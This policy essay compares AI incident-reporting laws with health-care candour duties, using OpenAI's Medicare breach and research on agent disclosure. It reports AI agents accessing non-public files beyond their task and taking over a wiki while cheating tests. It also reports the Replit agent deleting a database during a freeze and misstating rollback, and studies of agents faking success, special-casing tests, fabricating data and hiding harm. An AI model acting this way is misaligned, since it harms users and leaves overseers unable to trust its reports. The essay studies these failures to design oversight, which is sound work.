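In June 2026 OpenAI was running an experimental model intended only for internal use. One of the model's tasks was to research Australian government spending on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model got into non-public files on a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, hadn't noticed. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

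Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. The date of discovery comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. The time difference between the United States and Australia can shift some dates by a day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the access |
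|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens the non-public files | 0 |
| 11 August | OpenAI discovers this while reviewing past activity | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness; the national signals agency hears of it | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 93 |
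| 24 September | The government makes the incident public | 98 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes an apology | 102 |

OpenAI wrote in its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it "should have handled our response better". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the apology at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October.

No AI incident law clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify. The next table applies each rule to the case. It counts every deadline from 11 August and, for the candour duties, treats Services Australia as the patient.

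| Rule | Would this incident have counted? | Notice due if it had | Notice to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Probably not: the incident was outside the EU and the model was internal | Without undue delay; 16 August under the code of practice | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | Probably not: no injury or catastrophic harm, and no sign that the model deceived OpenAI | 26 August | Office of Emergency Services |
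| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; probably not for the same reasons | 14 August | Department of Financial Services |
| Scottish duty | No: no patient was harmed | As soon as reasonably practicable; 25 August as good practice | Services Australia |
| Victorian duty | No: no patient was harmed | 12 August, with an apology | Services Australia |

Even if the incident had met California's threshold, SB 53 wouldn't have ensured that Australia was told about it. The law lets the Office of Emergency Services pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments.

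A candour duty would have required much more of OpenAI. Under the Victorian timetable, it would have had to meet Services Australia by 25 August and send a written report by about 20 October. Under the Scottish rules, it would also have had to explain why the candour procedure began more than a month after the incident. Instead, Services Australia received an email 30 days after the discovery and a public apology 18 days later.

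A shorter deadline would have helped less than it appears, because OpenAI took 54 days to find the incident. Even if it had written within 72 hours of finding it, Australia would still have waited 57 days. OpenAI found the incident only because it began checking billions of past runs after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The reporting deadlines in these laws don't limit how long a developer can take to notice what its agents have done, and the candour duties have the same weakness.

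When the clock starts is also open to argument. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts". Under SB 53, a developer could argue that it hadn't "discovered" a critical incident until it had finished validating it. A Victorian hospital could cause a similar delay by holding another meeting to decide whether an event is a SAPSE.

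#### What the first notice contained

OpenAI called the matter a "security vulnerability" and emailed an inbox where the public reports security flaws, which may be why the agency's staff first treated it as a routine tip. The Guardian later reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that collects official statements and press reports. Patients in England have similarly complained about template letters.

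The email was also wrong or incomplete about credentials (passwords or keys). In it, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed them, but the company's later statement, quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*, listed them among the things the model had retrieved. Early accounts of hospital incidents can be wrong for innocent reasons too, but both candour procedures end with a written report that can correct them. In California, a developer that learns more after reporting "may file an amended report" but doesn't have to.

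Australia caused part of the delay. The email went unread for almost 36 hours, and senior officials heard about it nine days after it arrived. A reporting law should therefore name a recipient who is ready to act, as California's does.

### What Australia plans to do

Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, in a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 12 October, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This would address the problem of recognising incidents, because someone other than the developer would help decide what counts as one. No candour duty described here places an outsider inside a hospital to do this.

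On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting, but Recommendation 3 is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. It hasn't published the review's findings, so outsiders can't see how the reviewers judged OpenAI's conduct or the agency's.

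Recommendation 4 resembles the candour laws in two ways. It covers near misses as well as actual incidents, as Scotland's "could result in" test does. It also suggests legal protection for companies that disclose, for the same reason that Victoria protects hospital reviews. This protection would be modelled on Australia's existing limits on how the government can use information companies share about cyber incidents.

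The Australian government is also considering heavier penalties, including an offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A fine would have to be large to matter to a company like OpenAI. California's maximum of $1 million is hundreds of times the £1,600 that the Plymouth hospital trust paid, but only a thousandth of the global fund that OpenAI offered to use for better cyber defences in Australia. OpenAI isn't expected to face consequences. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

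Australia's plans follow the same pattern as the other AI laws. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations that the Australian government is considering for AI companies, including rapidly notifying it. None would require companies to tell other people or organisations affected by an incident. This made no difference in the Medicare case, because the government was the victim. A private hospital in the same position would have to rely on the government to pass the warning on.

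### Disclosures that no law required

Without a clear legal duty, developers decide for themselves what to disclose and when. OpenAI published its account of the Medicare incident 48 days after it discovered the access, and by then the government had already made the incident public.

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German website and used it as a message board while cheating in tests. OpenAI officials knew about the incident for weeks before the company acknowledged it on 5 September, after Reuters had published a story about it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) says the company didn't immediately answer questions about what it had known or why it had waited. In its statement, OpenAI said its disclosure practices needed to expand and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

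Both disclosures were legally voluntary, but someone else had already told the public. These cases can't show how often developers find an incident and don't disclose it, and Scotland's annual reports have the same limitation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law. They may have a commercial reason as well as a principled one, because a company that reports its incidents looks worse than a competitor that doesn't, much as NHS Highland looks worse than boards that publish less about their failings. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce that disadvantage, but only if they all looked equally hard for incidents.

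## What a disclosure duty for AI agents could take from health care

Most mistakes by AI agents, such as a deleted file or a refund that never went through, are far too small for the AI reporting laws to cover. The person who needs to know is usually the user who assigned the task, and the agent's report may be the only account that user reads.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reports. Lemkin discovered the loss himself. When he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission, it confirmed that it had and listed the instructions it had broken, according to Tom's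 Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*.

The agent wrote "This was a catastrophic failure on my part" and told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He tried the rollback function anyway and it worked, according to The Register's article in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

A Victorian hospital that behaved like this would have met the requirement to apologise and little else. Lemkin had to ask before he was told anything, and if he had believed the statement about rollback he might have lost his data for good. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and announced a separation of test and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. None of the changes in these press accounts concerned how the agent reports its errors. (Most of the details come from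 Lemkin's own posts, and a single case says nothing about how common this is.)

### How often agents report their own errors

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. It found 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 23% of these, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. That share grew over time, although problems of all kinds became less frequent. Only 1,504 episodes reached a visible resolution, and the agent corrected itself without pushback in just 3% of those. The 3% probably understates how often agents admit mistakes, because the study would have missed any mistake that an agent reported at once and the developer didn't object to.

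Yang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* by sampling reports whether or not anyone had complained. They compared 435 reports with the logs and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support. Many of these claims accompanied real work. One agent reported that a fix was live and healthy, but the health check it relied on was for the previous version. When developers challenged a false claim, they needed about four more exchanges on average to resolve it.

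Agents disclose much more when someone asks. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave three recent Claude models programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In 55 runs, the agent passed by adding a special case to fit the faulty test. Ghosh then asked for a final report covering anything the user should know, and the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 reports. In their visible text before this question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs, mostly because they wrote no visible text, and Haiku had mentioned it in two of three. These were small exercises that harmed nobody, but one question closed a very large gap in disclosure.

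Agents can also leave failures out of the reports they do write. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks with broken tools or missing files. When Kimi K2 couldn't open the file the user named, it gave an answer without mentioning the failure 97.5% of the time. GPT-4.1 did best on this task, at 27.5%. Some agents made up the contents of a missing file and saved it as if they had downloaded it. Extra instructions in the prompt reduced the problem only a little. Newer models have since replaced these, so the exact rates are out of date.

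Part of the problem is that agents don't notice the failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91% of trials when the tool returned an error message, but in 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents made up results when data was incomplete but mostly reported the failure honestly when they were refused permission.

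An agent that notices harm may still not disclose it. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on tasks where the harm became apparent only on screen. In three sets of runs, the agents carried out the harmful action without telling the user in 77%, 50% and 15% of cases. They carried it out and told the user in less than 2% of cases in every set. The researchers concluded that the agents generally saw the evidence and recognised the harm, but often acted anyway.

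Agents did better in other tests. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations coding jobs with a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs each, two configurations twice took the shortcut and reported the job as done, and most never did. Twelve runs is a small test, since an agent that did this one time in ten would still have more than a one-in-four chance of never doing it in 12 runs. Even so, the rates depend on the task, so no single percentage describes how candid agents are.

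Asking models about their habits is not a reliable way to learn what they do. *AgentHabit* (2026) found that models said in 96% of their answers that they explicitly admit mistakes when they correct themselves, but they did so in 23% of task records.

### Training models to confess

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI describes an attempt to train candour directly, in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking was trained to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer.

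On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke an instruction. The model would have left 11% of its violations unconfessed if it broke instructions in 40% of cases, and 44% if it broke them in 10%.

OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that it could fool. The model learned to exploit the judge in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate, apparently because admitting the trick was the easiest way to score well on them. This is encouraging, although OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and ran it on a small scale. Almost all the missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes that the model hadn't recognised. A confession goes to whoever requests it, usually the company running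 the model, which would still have to pass it on to the user.

Training may affect disclosure differently each time it is run. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times in the same way, rewarding it only for solving arithmetic puzzles. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In a related test, changing only how the computer rounded its calculations produced shares from 19% to 85%. The main experiments used models far smaller than commercial ones, and results for larger models were less clear-cut. Still, a developer can't assume that a new version will disclose as much as the last one.

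### Where agents differ from hospitals

A hospital has to reconstruct an incident from memories and incomplete notes, while an agent's software can record every command. Researchers can also rerun an agent's incident many times and count how often the agent discloses its mistake, which a hospital can't do with a patient's care. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt past incidents in simulated environments, reran them with one element changed to find the cause, and didn't accept the agents' own explanations as evidence.

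The incentives differ too. Fear of a lawsuit can keep a surgeon quiet, but an agent has no career or savings to lose, and its behaviour depends on training and instructions. A candour duty would have to bind the company that develops or uses the agent, because the company does have something to lose. To comply, the company would train, instruct and monitor its agents.

### The health-care features applied to agents

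| Feature | Does it carry over? | Tested or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Yes, and it can be more exact than a hospital's | Tested for tool failures; proposed for harm to users |
| Separate judge | Yes, if the judge checks claims against the log | Tested on coding reports |
| Deadline | Yes, counted from the action itself | Proposed |
| Written account to the person affected | Yes, but the company should apologise | Tested for asking the agent; proposed for notifying other people |
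| Log of every case | Yes, more easily than in hospitals | Tested for checking reports; proposed for rejected cases |
| Published rates | Only if outsiders measure them | Proposed |
| Protection for those who report | In a new form for agents; unchanged for staff | Tested on a small scale in training |

#### Trigger and judge

A company can base disclosure on a list of events that appear in an agent's log, such as deleting data that the agent didn't create, sending a payment, or acting after the user has told it to stop. Such a list leaves less to judgment than a threshold like "moderate" harm, which two honest doctors can interpret differently. Ireland's list of notifiable incidents is the closest model in health care.

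Explicit rules seem to work well on agents. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tool had failed asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state cut this rate roughly tenfold. None of the nine production prompts the researchers audited included instructions for tool failure. Feng and colleagues found something similar with a harmless phrase. It appeared in 0% to 90% of answers when training left its use open, but when they tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 trained models still followed the rule perfectly at the end.

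A disclosure rule can't help if the agent doesn't notice the event. For the listed events, a simple program that monitors the log could start the disclosure process instead. It would probably have caught the Replit deletion, because deleting a database takes a specific command, though it wouldn't catch a wrong but plausible number in a report.

Small providers find it hard to follow the Scottish rule that someone uninvolved must give the opinion, but a second AI model can check every report an agent writes. Yang and colleagues built a checker that splits a report into claims and compares each with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same underlying model caught 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims.

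Independent review achieves little on its own. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested how well five older models could judge whether agents had completed customer-service tasks. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because the agents' confident closing messages misled them. The agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of their failures on airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of their failures on telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the result. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways, so the customer may not explain the whole gap.

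*AgentSWE* (2026) suggests that a checker should look first at reports that claim completion. In one of its analyses, all nine unsupported final reports claimed completion, and the logs contradicted none of the 21 that admitted partial or complete failure. A company could therefore accept most admissions of failure and focus its checks on claims of completion.

#### Deadline and written account

No experiment seems to have tested a disclosure deadline for agents, but the case for one is stronger than in hospitals. An agent can write a notice in seconds, and the user often needs it before the agent's next step makes the damage worse. The deadline could run from the logged time of the action, so that companies couldn't delay disclosure, as Victorian hospitals can, by postponing the decision on whether an event counts. The duty would also need to limit how long a company can leave logs unchecked,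 since OpenAI took 54 days to find the Medicare incident.

A fast notice can be wrong, as the Replit agent's statement about rollback was, so the first notice should report only what is in the log. A notice such as "I deleted the customer table at 14:02. I haven't tested whether a backup works" would have been more useful to Lemkin than any apology. Software can produce an apology on request, so one from an agent means little. The apology should come from the company, as Masad's did.

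Given Ghosh's results, a compulsory final report is the easiest feature to adopt. But the user who receives it isn't always the person harmed. If a travel company's agent cancels the wrong customer's flight, its report goes to the company, and the customer may not find out until they reach the airport. The company should have to tell the customer what happened, just as a hospital has to tell the patient and not only its own managers. Extending the duty to the customer is a proposal, since the experiments measured only what agents told their users.

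#### Log and published rates

A log is only useful if someone compares it with what the agent said. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) treats the agent's plan, report and log as separate records and measures the differences between them. But a log may show that an agent sent an email without showing that the email went to the wrong client. Companies would also have to protect the private information in the log.

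The company should also keep records of the cases it decided not to disclose, as Safer Care Victoria tells hospitals to do. *Deviant Machines* (2026) goes further and calls for a count of the incidents that safeguards contained as well as those they failed to contain. Otherwise outsiders see only the misbehaviour that developers choose to publish.

Rates based on voluntary disclosures would be as hard to interpret as Scotland's annual reports. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public reports of agent failures and warns readers not to treat them as rates of failure in use. A useful rate would need outside testers and a new test for each version of the model, because disclosure varied so much between Feng and colleagues' training runs.

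#### Protection for those who report

A nurse may stay silent because managers punish people for mistakes. Training can have a similar effect on a model. If it rewards only correct answers, it can penalise every part of a failed attempt, including the sentence that admits the failure. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups of answers where it could arise. When they exempted the admission from that penalty in a small pilot, disclosure rose by an average of 19 percentage points.

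Confessions take this further. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the OpenAI researchers compare a confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which a model can turn itself in and keep the reward for its bad behaviour. The drawback is that training still rewards the bad behaviour. Hospitals face a milder version of this problem, and they usually protect the report while still correcting the care. A developer could likewise leave the confession unpunished and use it to find and fix flaws in later training tasks. But if the model could connect its confessions with the fixes, it might again have a reason not to confess.

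People still need the ordinary protections for reporting. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to American aviation, where NASA runs a confidential safety reporting scheme. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a proposal to separate AI incident reporting from liability and set up independent investigators. Both ideas come from aviation, and neither has been tried on AI companies long enough to judge.

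### Planting errors to measure disclosure

Health services rarely know how many eligible events they missed. Testers can avoid this problem with AI agents by planting errors and counting how many the agents report.

Suppose testers plant 200 known errors in an agent's work over a month, and the agent reports 150 of them, or 75%. During the same month it also reports 90 real errors, which nobody planted. If it reports real errors at the same rate as planted ones, about 120 real errors occurred (90 ÷ 0.75) and the agent left about 30 unreported. With a sample of 200 planted errors, the true reporting rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 81%, which would put the number of real errors between about 111 and 130.

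The calculation assumes that the agent is equally likely to report planted and real errors. That assumption fails if the agent recognises tests. If it recognises 100 of the 200 planted errors as tests and reports all of them, but reports only 50 of the other 100, its overall rate is still 75%. Its rate for real errors is then 50%, so the 90 reports imply 180 real errors, with 90 unreported instead of 30.

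It isn't clear how often this happens. Only one of 570 ordinary transcripts in Ghosh's study included a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts didn't include the models' private reasoning. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, three models could name the incident behind only 12 of 108 replications. That is some reassurance about memorised cases, though a model could suspect a test without knowing which incident it was based on.

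Planted errors can also be too easy. If testers plant tool failures with error messages, they might measure a reporting rate of about 91%, as in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, when the rate for silent failures is nearer 59%. They would then estimate 99 real errors from the same 90 reports, instead of 153. An agent might also report its own mistakes less readily than a tool's faults. Impossible tasks like Ghosh's are better in this respect, because the agent itself chooses to take the shortcut.

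Someone also has to check the 90 unplanted reports. If 18 are false alarms, only 72 are real, and the estimate falls to 96 errors.

The best safeguard is an independent review of ordinary records, which hospitals rarely use. Reviewers could take a random sample of an agent's real sessions, find the errors in the logs, and count how many the agent had reported. If the agent reports 75% of the errors that testers planted but only half of those the reviewers find, the planted errors are too easy or too recognisable.

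### Objections and replies

A duty to report errors could lead agents to send users too many trivial notices. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents reported problems that didn't exist in 27% of baseline trials. If an agent with that rate did 1,000 tasks a week and 50 went wrong, it would produce about 255 false reports. Even if it reported all 50 real problems, five out of six reports would be false, and most people would soon stop reading them.

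The best reply is to sort the reports by severity before anyone sees them. Only the listed serious events would interrupt the user, and everything else would go into a log for a checker to examine. Health services already do something similar when they keep minor harm out of the statutory procedure. The risk, which hospitals also face, is that a serious error graded as minor would sit in the log unread, so outsiders would need to sample the minor reports too. Testers should count false alarms alongside missed errors. Otherwise, a developer could get a high disclosure rate by having its agent report everything.

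The worry that training teaches models to sound candid without being candid is harder to answer. The Replit agent's apology sounded frank but came with a false statement about the data. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models on 770 short exchanges in which they admitted or denied simple factual errors, aiming to make them report hidden objectives too. A model could learn little more than the wording from such exchanges. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that misaligned models' descriptions of themselves can differ from their behaviour, depending on the training data, and warned against relying on self-reports alone.

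Developers can respond by rewarding confessions for accuracy, checked against the log, and ignoring how sorry they sound. OpenAI's experiment with the weak judge suggests that this can work even when the checking is imperfect, as long as telling the truth is easier than inventing a convincing story. A LessWrong discussion, *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, doubts that this will last, because if a capable model says that everything is fine, checking that statement may be as hard as checking the original work. This seems right for subtle errors, such as a hidden flaw in a long piece of research. A deleted database or a test that never ran is much easier to check, so a duty could begin with errors like these.

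Finally, published rates could reward agents for not noticing their errors, as they rewarded hospital B in the earlier example. The risk is greater with agents because a developer can train a model to improve the figure the developer has to publish. Feng and colleagues found that checking an answer and admitting a failure are separate steps, so training could weaken the first without affecting the second. A model that rarely checked its work would find few errors and could still report all of them.

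An agent's disclosure rate should be calculated as a share of errors that the agent had no part in counting, either errors that testers planted or errors that reviewers found in real logs. An agent that notices fewer errors would then score worse. Testers would have to keep the planted errors secret and replace them often, or developers could train agents on them. A company might also limit what its logs record, leaving reviewers fewer errors to find, so the duty would have to specify what a log contains.
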